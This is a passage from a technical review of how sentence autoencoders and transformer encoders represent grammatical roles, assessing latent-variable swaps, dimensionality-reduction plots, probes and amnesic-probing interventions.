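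Felhi used a parser only afterwards, to find four roles in the decoded sentences. The verb is the root of the dependency tree, if the parser tags it as a verb. The subject and direct object are the whole phrases that the parser links to the verb in those roles. The prepositional object is the phrase under a preposition attached directly to the verb. In "a young man is sitting on the beach", the verb is "sitting", the subject is "a young man" and the prepositional object is "the beach".

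To measure the decoder, Felhi draws latent vectors at random from the prior, decodes them, redraws one variable at a time and decodes again. The influence of variable l on role r is

Γ(r, l) = (pairs in which the text of role r changes) / (pairs in which both sentences contain role r).

The decoder always picks the most probable next word, so any difference within a pair comes from the redrawn variable. For each role, Felhi subtracts the second-highest influence from the highest. If one variable changes the subject in 70% of pairs and the next most influential changes it in 40%, the gap for subjects is 0.3. The separation score is the sum of the gaps for the four roles, so its maximum is 4. Felhi also counts how many different variables have the highest influence on at least one role, because a single variable that controlled every role could get a high score.

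In the encoder, a role's influence on a variable is the share of sentences containing that role in which the variable's attention is strongest on one of the role's words. The table gives averages over five training runs on SNLI with β = 0.4. The position baseline assumes that each role is always at its median position.

| Model | Encoder score | Variables that come top | Decoder score | Variables that come top |
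|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position baseline | 0.98 | 3.0 | | |
| Recurrent VAE | | | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Transformer VAE | | | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| ADVAE, 4 variables | 1.43 | 3.0 | 0.84 | 3.0 |
| ADVAE, 8 variables | 1.75 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

The recurrent VAE scored slightly higher than ADVAE on the decoder side, but it used fewer than two variables for the four roles. ADVAE separated the roles into three groups. In the four-variable model that Felhi examined in detail, one variable mainly controlled the subject, another the verb, and a third both kinds of object. The separation is real but limited, since a decoder score of 0.84 over four roles means the top variable changed its role only 21 percentage points more often than the runner-up.

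The comparison with the transformer VAE is uneven because Felhi varied whole vectors in ADVAE but single numbers in the two other VAEs. Changing one number among many may have little effect on the sentence, which would keep the gaps small even if the model separated roles well.

Part of ADVAE's overlap comes from what Felhi calls co-adaptation, in which the decoder changes other words to keep the sentence plausible. Swapping the object variable between "a woman is talking on a train" and "a man is playing with his dog" gave "a man is playing the guitar with a goal" and "a woman is performing a trick". Neither output contains the train or the dog. Felhi tried to reduce co-adaptation by letting some latent variables depend on others, but the decoder score fell to between 0.59 and 0.69.

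The four-variable model's decoder score was only 0.22 to 0.23 on Yelp reviews, where fewer sentences have a regular subject, verb and object. The measurements were also less reliable there, because the extraction rules are designed for sentences whose main word is a verb.

The encoder scores higher than the position baseline, which is evidence that its attention follows more than fixed positions. The decoder scores have no such baseline. A variable that controlled the first few words would look like a subject variable, because it would change the subject of nearly every SNLI sentence.

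### First words and sentence length

Text autoencoders tend to store the first words of a text. Bosc and Vincent (2020, *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*) compared recurrent VAEs with a language model that had no latent vector, measuring how well each model predicted the word at each position. Where the VAE did better, its latent vector had probably supplied information about the word at that position or the words just after it.

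The gains were concentrated on the first couple of words and near the end of the text, where the VAEs that could store more had about half the language model's loss. Gains near the end can come from storing the text's length. In the Yelp data, for example, the last punctuation mark always comes just before the end, so predicting its position is the same as predicting the length.

Bosc and Vincent then encoded and decoded texts from four datasets of news, reviews and questions. The decoded text began with the right word 30% to 57% of the time. A baseline that used only the text's topic or sentiment, and predicted the most common first word for it, was right 11% to 14% of the time. The results for length were less consistent. On Yelp, 33.7% of the decoded texts had the right length, against 9.7% for the baseline, but on news the VAE did slightly worse than the baseline.

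These VAEs could store very little. Bosc and Vincent held the KL term close to a target of 2 or 8 nats, and even 8 nats is only enough to pick out one of about 3,000 equally likely sentences (e⁸ ≈ 2,981). They suggest that first words get priority because the loss on them is highest early in training, but they did not test this.

One of their remedies was to train the encoder with a decoder that predicts the same word probabilities at every position, then freeze the encoder and train an ordinary recurrent decoder on its vectors. On the Yahoo data, the share of correct first words fell from 56.6% to about 38%. Topic and sentiment were at least as easy to predict as before on most datasets. But this remedy could make the vectors worse at representing word roles, because training with a decoder that ignores order doesn't require the encoder to store who did what. Another remedy, an encoder that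 ignores word order, would give "the doctor helped the lawyer" and its reverse the same code.

Some autoencoders store more than a bag of words. *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders* describes a 2018 model whose codes predicted the bag of words better than the bag of words predicted the codes. The codes also changed when words were swapped, though a code that recorded only positions would do the same.

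Nobody has shown that ADVAE has the same bias as these recurrent models. Felhi could check by applying Bosc and Vincent's position-by-position comparison to each of ADVAE's variables, or by decoding sentences that do not begin with their subject.

### Posterior collapse and the decoder's contribution

After posterior collapse, the decoder ignores z, so redrawing or swapping variables changes nothing. Bosc and Vincent prevent this with a technique called free bits, which replaces the KL term with

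max(KL, λ).

The training loss does not penalize the first λ nats of information, so it does not push the encoder to store less than that. But this controls only how much the encoder stores, and it could use all λ nats to encode the first words.

Probe results can also be misleading when a latent dimension has almost collapsed. Suppose one dimension has a mean of +0.05 for active sentences and −0.05 for passive ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Its KL term is only 0.00125 nats. A probe on the means would classify every sentence correctly, but the decoder receives random samples, and a sample has the correct sign for the sentence's voice only 52% of the time. Bosc and Vincent found this problem in a nearly collapsed model of Yelp reviews, where a classifier recovered the sentiment with an F1 score of 81.5% from the means but did no better than chance on the samples.

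Decoded text reflects more than the latent code. Swapping a latent variable between two sentences will show the subject moving only if the encoder stored the subject in that variable, the decoder uses it, and the parser finds it in the output. A swap can fail at any of these three steps. A successful swap may also partly result from the decoder, which has learned which words usually go together and can fill in what the code lacks.

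Felhi's decoder score avoids part of this problem, since its latent vectors come from the prior and not from encoded sentences. It therefore describes the decoder and the parser. The attention score describes the encoder, but strong attention to the subject does not prove that the variable stored the subject. Several controls would help to separate the contributions:

- Train a probe on samples of z. This tests the encoder without using the decoder, and samples avoid the problem with means.
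- Freeze the encoder, train a new decoder and repeat the swaps. An effect that disappears depended on the original decoder.
- Swap in a variable drawn at random from the prior. If the intended subject appears about as often as it does after a real swap, the decoder is guessing it.
- Use simple sentences with known roles and check a sample of the outputs by hand, to measure the parser's errors.

### Models that separate syntax from meaning

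ADVAE had to find its own division of the sentence. Other researchers have built the division into training. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, gave a VAE one variable for meaning and one for syntax, and added three losses to push them apart:

- The paraphrase reconstruction loss exchanges the meaning variables of two paraphrases and requires the decoder to rebuild both sentences.
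- The discriminative paraphrase loss requires the meaning variables of paraphrases to be more similar than those of unrelated sentences, by a set margin.
- The word position loss requires a small network to predict each word's position from the word and the syntax variable.

They tested each variable on both meaning and syntax tasks. For meaning, they correlated the similarity of two sentences' variables with human similarity ratings. For syntax, they gave each sentence the parse of its nearest neighbour among sentences of the same length, and compared that parse with the sentence's own. Using a random neighbour gave an F1 of 19.2, and using the best available neighbour gave 71.1.

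| Training | Human ratings, meaning variable (%) | Human ratings, syntax variable (%) | Parse F1, meaning variable | Parse F1, syntax variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra losses | 45.5 | 40.8 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| All three losses | 72.3 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| All three, with recurrent networks | 72.9 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 |

The variables were almost interchangeable without the extra losses and clearly different with them. The split was incomplete, since the meaning variable still predicted parses better than a random neighbour did.

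These tests provide little evidence about word roles. Even in the version with recurrent networks, the encoder for the meaning variable averages word vectors, so only the syntax variable could carry information to the decoder about who helped whom.

*Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses parse trees instead of paraphrases. The model learns to predict a sentence's bag of words from the meaning variable, and the sentence's parse tree, written as a sequence of labels, from the syntax variable. Two adversaries, extra networks trained alongside the model, learn to predict the words from the syntax variable and the tree from the meaning variable, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

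Bao and colleagues realised that this was not enough, because a decoder could rebuild many sentences from the meaning variable alone by putting the bag of words into a likely order, leaving the syntax variable with no effect. They therefore added adversaries trained to rebuild the whole sentence from one variable, and trained the encoder to make these fail too. They report that the model generated better paraphrases than an ordinary VAE and could sometimes transfer one sentence's syntax to another. But even when an adversary fails, a stronger probe may still find information in the variable, so training a new probe on the frozen variables would better test whether they separate meaning from syntax.

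Neither prediction target records who did what. The two doctor-and-lawyer sentences have the same bag of words, and they have the same tree because the tree sequence contains no words. The model must still store the difference somewhere to rebuild the sentences, but the design doesn't determine where.

Felhi's second model, QKVAE, is designed to make a similar split without paraphrases or parses. In attention, each item has a value, which is the information it passes on, and a key, which determines when the decoder uses it. QKVAE computes all the keys from one latent variable and the values from several others. Ideally, the values would represent "child", "wear" and "cloak", and the keys would determine whether the decoder writes "a child wears a cloak" or "a cloak is worn by a child".

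With four value variables, QKVAE had a decoder score of 1.31 on SNLI, compared with ADVAE's 0.84, and between 0.87 and 1.05 on Yelp, compared with about 0.2. On SNLI its encoder score was lower, at 1.06. Felhi expected this, because a value variable should attend to different grammatical roles in sentences with different syntax. If that is the reason, the variables may be closer to agents and patients than to subjects and objects. However, Felhi did not score active and passive sentences separately.

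In one printed example involving a passive, Felhi combined the meaning of "we have destroyed the 49th armored division" with the syntax of "concomitant usage is not recommended". QKVAE produced "this military force will be destroyed", where the division is the subject but is still what gets destroyed. A version of Chen and colleagues' model designed for paraphrasing produced "armored division hasn't destroyed", which makes the division the destroyer. A single example can't establish that QKVAE preserves roles. Its outputs were usually only loosely related in meaning to the source sentence, with an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.84 for true paraphrases and 0.14 for unrelated sentences.

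### Regions for roles and their content

In a 2026 thesis, Zhang looks for roles in regions of the latent space instead of in separate variables. The thesis applies Optimus, the VAE that joins BERT to GPT-2, to short scientific explanations. Zhang groups sentences by a semantic role and the word that fills it. For example, "Animals require food" would belong to the groups ARG0-animal, PRED-require and ARG1-food, where ARG0 is roughly the agent, PRED the predicate and ARG1 roughly the patient. Zhang then uses traversal, changing latent dimensions step by step, to move a sentence from one group's region to another's, such as from "water" to "something" or from "cause" to "mean".

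These moves change the word but keep the role, so they could succeed in a space organised only by vocabulary. Comparing the same word in different roles is a better test. Zhang does this for "animal" and reports clearer separation between its roles after adding an invertible network, which rearranges the latent space without losing information. But the network learned from labelled groups, so the result shows that training can separate the roles, not that the autoencoder already had.

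Zhang's T5VQVAE passes the decoder one vector per token instead of a single sentence vector, after replacing each token's vector with the closest entry in a learned codebook. Zhang reports traversals that control individual concepts in a sentence. But with one vector per token, position is an even simpler explanation for control over roles, since changing the vector for the first noun would change the subject of most English sentences.

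## Plots of encoded sentences as evidence

Researchers can draw a scatter plot for any encoder because it needs only the sentence vectors, whereas traversals and swaps also need a decoder. They reduce each vector to two numbers, plot it as a point and colour the points by a grammatical property. If each colour forms its own group, the property appears to organise the representation. But the reduction discards most of each vector, and some reduction methods create or exaggerate groups.

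### From hundreds of numbers to two

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction v₁ along which the vectors vary most, and then the direction v₂, at right angles to v₁, along which they vary most among the remaining directions. After subtracting the average vector, it plots each vector x at the point (v₁ · x, v₂ · x). This projection never increases the distance between two points, so a gap between groups in a PCA plot also exists in the full space.

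An overlap is much less informative. Suppose the encodings have a variance of 50 along a direction that tracks sentence length, 30 along one that tracks topic, and 2 along one that tracks word roles. A two-dimensional PCA plot will show length and topic, and the roles may overlap completely even if the third direction separates them perfectly. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP suit that purpose better.

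t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep each point's neighbours close to it:

1. For each point i, it converts distances in the full space into probabilities that add up to 1. Point j gets p(j | i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²), where the sum covers every point except i.
2. It adjusts the width σ_i to reach a chosen perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Probabilities spread evenly over 30 points have a perplexity of 30.
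3. It combines p(j | i) and p(i | j) into a single value p_ij for each pair.
4. In the plot, it gives each pair a value q_ij proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²), where y_i and y_j are the plotted positions.
5. It moves the points to reduce Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

A pair adds a lot to this sum if its points are neighbours in the full space but far apart in the plot. A pair whose points are far apart in the full space has a p_ij near zero and adds almost nothing, so the method does little to preserve long distances.

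UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes others apart. It is closely related to t-SNE. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing t-SNE's exaggeration setting produced a range of plots that included UMAP's. Small values gave more distinct clusters, while large values strengthened the attraction between points and emphasised connections between clusters. The same vectors can therefore appear as separate or connected clusters, depending on this setting.

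*Ptolemy* (2026) uses UMAP to map steps in data analysis. It treats nearby points as similar, but gives no meaning to the axes and does not rely on empty regions. It takes a large distance to mean that two points are unrelated, but not to measure how unrelated they are. Even the neighbours are not fully reliable, because two dimensions often cannot preserve all the neighbour relations of a high-dimensional space.

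### Clusters that come from the method

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew.

| Feature of the plot | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other | The clusters looked about the same size |
| Gaps between clusters | Three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another | Correct at perplexity 50, but equal gaps at lower values; with 200 points per cluster, no value they tried worked |
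| Apparent clusters | 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Dramatic clumps at perplexity 2 |
| Breaks in a shape | Points along a knotted loop, plotted five times at perplexity 2 | Three of the five runs broke the loop, each differently |

The second step of the method produces the equal sizes. It gives each point in a dense cluster a small σ_i and each point in a sparse cluster a large one, which evens out the density.

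Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that even with a sensible perplexity, strongly clustered and barely clustered data can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j | i) by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same.

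The clusters, however, become much weaker. Bergam and colleagues measure their strength with the silhouette score, which for each point is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances turns 1 and 9 into 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76 and the score falls to 0.004.

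The order of each point's neighbours does not change, so the clusters still exist in a weak sense. A wide gap in a t-SNE plot can show that sentences with the same label tend to be neighbours, but not that the label accounts for much of the difference between sentences. The exact construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, which makes it a worst case for large collections of sentences. But Bergam and colleagues note that distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal anyway. They also found that t-SNE can miss real clusters. Adding a single point at the centre of data with two clusters made both disappear from the plot.

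### Grammatical relations in 11 languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) produced an early and influential picture of grammar in a language model in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. They trained a structural probe on 11 languages to transform each word's vector into one with 32 numbers. For each word, they subtracted its transformed vector from that of its head, then plotted 100,000 of these differences with t-SNE.

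The probe's training data contained no link types, yet the points formed clusters that largely matched the annotated types. Links of the same type from different languages fell into the same cluster, and subjects were separate from objects.

Chi and colleagues checked several ways the plot could be misleading. In a smaller plot of English and French, the clusters appeared at perplexities of 5, 10, 30 and 50, so they did not depend on a single perplexity setting. A version of the model with random attention layers produced much less coherent clusters, mostly of individual words, with English "for" in one cluster and French "pour" in another. The shared clusters therefore depended on what the attention layers had learned.

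Two further plots limit the claim. When Chi and colleagues replaced t-SNE with PCA, they saw no significant trends, so the type of link was not among the largest sources of variation even in the 32-number space. When they kept t-SNE but used PCA instead of the probe to reduce the full hidden states to 32 numbers, most large clusters survived but subjects and objects overlapped. The clear separation between subjects and objects therefore depended on a probe trained on annotated trees.

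Word order also affected the clusters. Nouns in obliques, such as "park" in "in the park", generally clustered with the subjects if they came near the start of the sentence and with the objects otherwise. The definite article formed a separate cluster when it began a sentence. Part of the apparent subject cluster could therefore be a cluster of early nouns. Chi and colleagues call their comparison with the annotated types qualitative and do not measure the agreement. The polar probe later measured how well the directions of such differences separate link types, but it was trained on labelled links.

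### Fourteen phrase patterns in five numbers

Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Are there identifiable structural parts in the sentence embedding whole?*, produced much clearer clusters by training a network to compress sentence vectors. They built French and English sentences from a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase, such as "The computers with the program of the experiment are broken". Each phrase could be singular or plural, but the verb had to agree with the subject. This gives 2 patterns with no prepositional phrase, 4 with one and 8 with two, or 14 in total.

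The sentence vectors came from Electra, a 2020 model trained to detect which words in a text another model has replaced. Nastase and Merlo arranged the 768-number vector of the start token in a 32-by-24 grid. A convolutional encoder compressed the grid to a code of five numbers, and a decoder expanded a sample of that code into a new 768-number vector, ê.

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, the network did not have to reproduce its input. Its target e⁺ was the vector of a different sentence with the same pattern, and it also received vectors e⁻ of sentences with other patterns. The loss was

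max(0, 1 − cos(ê, e⁺) + average cos(ê, e⁻)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, 1)).

If ê has a cosine of 0.9 with the target and an average cosine of 0.6 with the others, the first term is 0.7. The second term is the usual VAE penalty for storing information in the code.

A t-SNE plot of the codes showed a tight cluster for each pattern, even for patterns that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. But the loss would produce such clusters whenever training succeeds. Scale all the vectors to length 1, and let m be the average vector for the correct pattern and m′ the average for the other patterns. As long as the first term is above zero, its expected value is almost exactly

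1 − ê · (m − m′).

This is lowest when ê points along m − m′, which is the same for every sentence with that pattern. Because the target is a random sentence, the input's specific words don't help predict it, and the KL term penalises storing them. The best solution is therefore close to one code per pattern. The clusters show what the network learned to do with Electra's vectors, not how Electra arranges sentences.

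Clusters among the training sentences could arise even without any information about patterns. Recording which of 14 arbitrary groups each of the 2,576 training sentences belongs to takes about 9,800 bits (2,576 × log₂ 14). The network has 106,603 parameters, so in principle the network could memorise the groups.

The scores on 798 held-out sentences are better evidence. For each sentence, the network had to pick the only one of eight candidates with the matching pattern. It reached an F1 of 0.9992 in French and 0.997 in English. Because it always picked exactly one candidate, F1 equals accuracy, and guessing would score 0.125. Memorising arbitrary groups would not help with new sentences, so Electra's vectors must contain information that reveals the pattern.

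That information could be as simple as the presence of particular words. Nastase and Merlo split the sentences at random, so the same phrases could appear in both training and test sentences. A network that recognised "experiments" could predict a plural second prepositional phrase without representing phrases at all. Sentence length would help much less. It indicates roughly how many phrases there are, but if all patterns were equally common, even the exact number of phrases would identify the pattern only 3 times in 14.

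Nastase and Merlo ran the same test on four other encoders:

- BERT: 0.91;
- RoBERTa: 0.89;
- MPNet, tuned to measure sentence similarity: 0.67;
- LaBSE, tuned to match sentences with their translations: 0.43.

The loss and the compression network were the same, so they alone cannot explain Electra's near-perfect score. This comparison is more informative than the plot. Nastase and Merlo conclude that tuning a model for sentence meaning removes information about structure. The information may instead still be there but be harder for this network to extract, since its filter size came from earlier experiments on BERT sentence vectors.

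They also varied each of the five values in the code and recorded which patterns the network confused. Changing the first value made it confuse patterns that differed in whether the second prepositional phrase was singular or plural, while changing the second or third made it confuse patterns with singular and plural subjects. The decoder therefore used these parts of the code for different distinctions, which could not have been inferred from the t-SNE plot.

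In a second experiment, they trained the compression network together with a second network that solved puzzles. Each puzzle gave seven sentences, and the second network had to choose the next one. The compression network was now trained to reconstruct each sentence itself, so the loss no longer rewarded using the same code for sentences with the same pattern. In puzzles about subject-verb agreement, the clusters for the 14 patterns became less distinct, but singular and plural subjects were clearly separate. This is what one would expect if the training goal determines the clusters, though the data had also changed.

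Other puzzles involved semantic roles. "The tools were loaded by the buyer" and "Bags were loaded by the buyer" have the same syntax, but the buyer moves the tools and fills the bags. In a t-SNE plot, these two kinds of sentence formed neighbouring but separate clusters. Nastase and Merlo take this as evidence that the codes capture semantic roles. But nouns for containers differ in meaning from nouns for their contents, so the clusters could reflect that difference instead. A stricter test would use the same noun in both roles, as in "The boxes were loaded onto the truck" and "The boxes were loaded with tools".

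### Distant vectors with the same information

Plots also mislead if closeness in the vector space has little to do with grammar. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared three vectors for each sentence: the start token's, the average over all tokens, and a random token's. In Electra and DeBERTa, the cosine between the start-token vector and the average was near zero. If cosine measured shared information, these two vectors would have little information in common.

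They then trained the compression network on one kind of vector and tested it on another, using the English sentences with 14 patterns. The table gives average F1 scores over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | Start token | 0.896 | 0.789 | 0.227 | 0.955 |
| Start token | Average | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.130 | 0.971 |
| Average | Start token | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.174 | 0.999 |
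| Average | Average | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.325 | 0.997 |

For Electra, a network trained on averages worked almost perfectly on start-token vectors, so both must contain the pattern information in a similar form. Vectors can share information in this way even when their cosine is low. For example, [10, 0, 1] and [0, 10, 1] have a cosine of about 0.01 but the same third number. If that number records whether the subject is plural, a network that uses only that number will work on both vectors. The large differences in the first two numbers dominate the cosine, and they would also dominate a PCA plot.

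RoBERTa's start-token and average vectors were close together but performed very differently on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine similarity is a poor guide to the linguistic information that vectors share. In their t-SNE plots of the five-number codes, the three kinds of vector fall into the same regions, which is consistent with this conclusion. The plots used default settings and showed training sentences, so the cross-tests are stronger evidence. Citing earlier work, Nastase and Merlo also say that a network can work out the pattern from clues in the vectors, such as phrase boundaries and number, but that the vectors do not contain the pattern itself as an abstraction.

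Electra's start-token vectors scored 0.955 here and 0.997 in the 2024 experiment on English. This difference is larger than the variation between runs in either study would suggest.

### Could sentence length arrange the points?

Patterns in any plot of sentence vectors may well reflect sentence length. Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, cite an earlier finding that BERT's sentence vectors mostly reflect length and word choice.

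Xiao and Wang (2019), in *Text Modeling with Syntax-Aware Variational Autoencoders*, coloured their plot by sentence length. Their autoencoder had one latent vector for general content and another for syntax, each with 32 numbers. A second decoder was trained to rebuild the sentence's sequence of part-of-speech tags from the syntax vector, so here too the training objective favoured the structure that the plot showed.

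Their t-SNE plot shows the syntax vectors of test sentences from a corpus of books, with darker points for shorter sentences. Red points mark sentences with one of a few chosen tag sequences. Sentences with identical tags fall in almost the same place, and those with similar tags are close together.

Sentences with identical tags also have the same number of words, so a vector that recorded only length would put them in the same place. But it would put every other sentence of that length there too, so the useful comparison is between sentences of equal length with different tags. Colouring by length helps a reader make this comparison, but Xiao and Wang do not measure whether sentences with similar tags are still neighbours when length is held constant.

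Their decoder results show that the syntax vector encodes more than sentence length. When the model inferred the vector from the text alone, the decoder's top guess was the correct tag sequence 35% of the time, and one of its top ten guesses was correct 59% of the time. On average, its top guess was 1.83 insertions, deletions or substitutions away from the correct sequence. Length alone could not give this accuracy, because sentences of the same length can have many different tag sequences. Length could still explain the overall arrangement of the plot.

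Even a perfect arrangement by tags would reveal nothing about who did what, since the two doctor-and-lawyer sentences have identical tags.

### A plot with a measurement behind it

In their work on rebuilding vectors from words and roles, Zhang and McCoy avoided the problem of length by using a fixed template. They took groups of sentences that differed only in the subject and plotted their ModernBERT vectors with PCA. Arrows between the points show how the vector moves when one subject replaces another, such as when "the actor will see the chef" becomes "the linguist will see the chef". Arrows for the same replacement look nearly parallel.

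Arrows that are parallel in a two-dimensional plot could point in very different directions in the other dimensions. Zhang and McCoy therefore also measured the changes between the sentence vectors themselves, so readers can check the result without relying on the plot. Changes for the same replacement had an average cosine of 0.89 with each other, and changes calculated from their formula had an average cosine of 0.94 with the real ones.

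Neither length nor the other words, which each replacement leaves unchanged, can explain the 0.89. But the measurement does not show that the vector encodes "linguist" as the subject. If a sentence vector were just the sum of its word vectors, replacing "actor" with "linguist" would always change it by the same amount in the same direction, giving a cosine of 1. To test for roles, researchers could make the same replacement in the object position and compare the two changes. They would be identical for a sum of word vectors but should differ for a vector that combines words with roles.

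### Tests for a plot

The simplest test ignores the plot and counts neighbours in the full space. For each of n sentences, find the k nearest sentences and calculate

agreement = (number of neighbours with the same label) / (n × k).

The chance level is roughly the sum of the squared label frequencies. With 14 equally common patterns it is 1/14, or about 7%, but with two labels that cover 90% and 10% of the sentences it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, or 82%. For a trained code like Nastase and Merlo's, it would be worth calculating the agreement for both the five-number codes and Electra's original vectors. High agreement in the codes but low agreement in the original vectors would mean that patterns could be decoded from Electra's vectors, but that sentences with the same pattern were not generally close together there. It would also help to exclude neighbours that share a phrase with the sentence,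 since they may be close because of the shared words.

Shuffling the label colours on a finished plot shows how closely the labels would match the clusters by chance. If the labels influenced training, as they did in Nastase and Merlo's network, the researcher must shuffle them and retrain the network. The 14 groups would then be arbitrary, so the network should drop to chance on new sentences. If the training sentences still formed clear clusters, the original clusters could have come from memorisation.

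A plot from an untrained encoder, such as the one Chi and colleagues made, is another useful baseline. Even an untrained encoder might do well on Nastase and Merlo's sentences, because a few words are enough to identify the pattern.

Repeating the projection with different random seeds and settings reveals unstable features, such as the breaks in the knotted loop. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) shows well-defined UMAP clusters that are artefacts, and suggests taking the median of several projections or slightly altering the data before each one. But features that appear in every run can also be misleading. In Bergam and colleagues' construction, the barely clustered data have exactly the same possible t-SNE plots as the strongly clustered data, so every run on the barely clustered data would exaggerate the clusters.

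None of these four tests separates roles from length or vocabulary. For that, researchers need matched sentences. They could take two nouns and many verbs, and write four sentences for each verb:

- "The doctor helped the lawyer."
- "The lawyer helped the doctor."
- "The lawyer was helped by the doctor."
- "The doctor was helped by the lawyer."

The two active sentences have the same words and length, and so do the two passive ones. For each active sentence, the researcher checks which passive is closer in the full vector space. The passive with the same agent has the nouns in the opposite order and a different grammatical subject. It should be closer nearly every time if closeness depends on the agent, almost never if it depends on noun order or grammatical subject, and about half the time if it depends on none of the three.

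## Interventions that test whether a model uses the structure

A distance test can show that a model's vectors are organised partly by agent, but not that the model uses this information when it predicts a word. To test that, researchers edit the vectors while the model is running and observe its output. Some edits remove a property, while others replace its value, as when McCoy and colleagues moved words to new roles in GPT-OSS. Either kind of edit can change the output for reasons unrelated to the property.

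### Removing a property from BERT

If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse without them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this with a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. It starts with a linear probe. For a property with two values, let θ be the probe's weight vector. The matrix

P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

deletes the part of a hidden state h that lies along θ. If θ = [1, 1] and h = [3, 1], then Ph = [1, −1]. Multiplying θ by this new vector gives zero, so the probe can no longer tell one label from the other.

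One projection is rarely enough. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the procedure, points out that several directions often carry part of the same information. The researcher therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, deletes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does much better than guessing the most common label. After k rounds the state is

h′ = P_k … P₂P₁h.

A property with more than two values loses one direction per value in each round.

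Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
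| Type of dependency link | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for dependency links is hard to interpret because the test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, and removing almost any 738 would ruin its predictions. The result for parts of speech is clearer, since removing them hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Probes could decode phrase boundaries, scoring about 25 points above a guess of the most common label, but BERT predicted words just as well without them, though it may have used them in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues masked the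 words, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers made predictions somewhat worse.

They concluded that probe accuracy does not indicate how much a model relies on a property. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction is −0.09. However, named entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because one label is very common. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label changes the correlation to 0.77. With only six properties, neither correlation is statistically significant. The loss is also larger for each property that had more directions removed, and the number removed ranges from 22 to 738. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence than the correlation that a model can leave a decodable property unused.

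When words were masked, removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy much more for some words than for others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This gap makes sense because knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. After the removal, BERT often put a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and".

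### Grammatical number in nouns and verbs

Word prediction draws on many kinds of information, so it is an imprecise test of whether a model uses any one of them. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, removed grammatical number and chose a task that BERT cannot solve without it. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", they masked "goes" and checked whether BERT gave it a higher probability than "go". To get this right, BERT needs information about whether "boy" is singular. They removed number from the subject noun's state or from the masked verb's state, one layer at a time, using sentences from Wikipedia.

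Removing number from the noun lowered accuracy by 22 to 32 points up to layer 6, 9 points at layer 7 and 4 at layer 8, and had no effect from layer 9 onwards. Removing it from the masked verb had almost no effect through layer 8, but lowered accuracy by 9 points at layer 9 and 33 at layer 11. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point from layer 1 onwards. BERT therefore seems to have passed the subject's number to the verb by about layer 8, after which it no longer relies on the copy at the noun.

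BERT also encoded number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Deleting the noun directions from the masked verb did not impair agreement, and neither did deleting the verb directions from the noun. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number almost perfectly from nouns, verbs and masked verbs, but deleting its directions from the masked verb had little effect on agreement. A researcher who used only this probe could have concluded that BERT did not use number at the verb, when it was using other directions.

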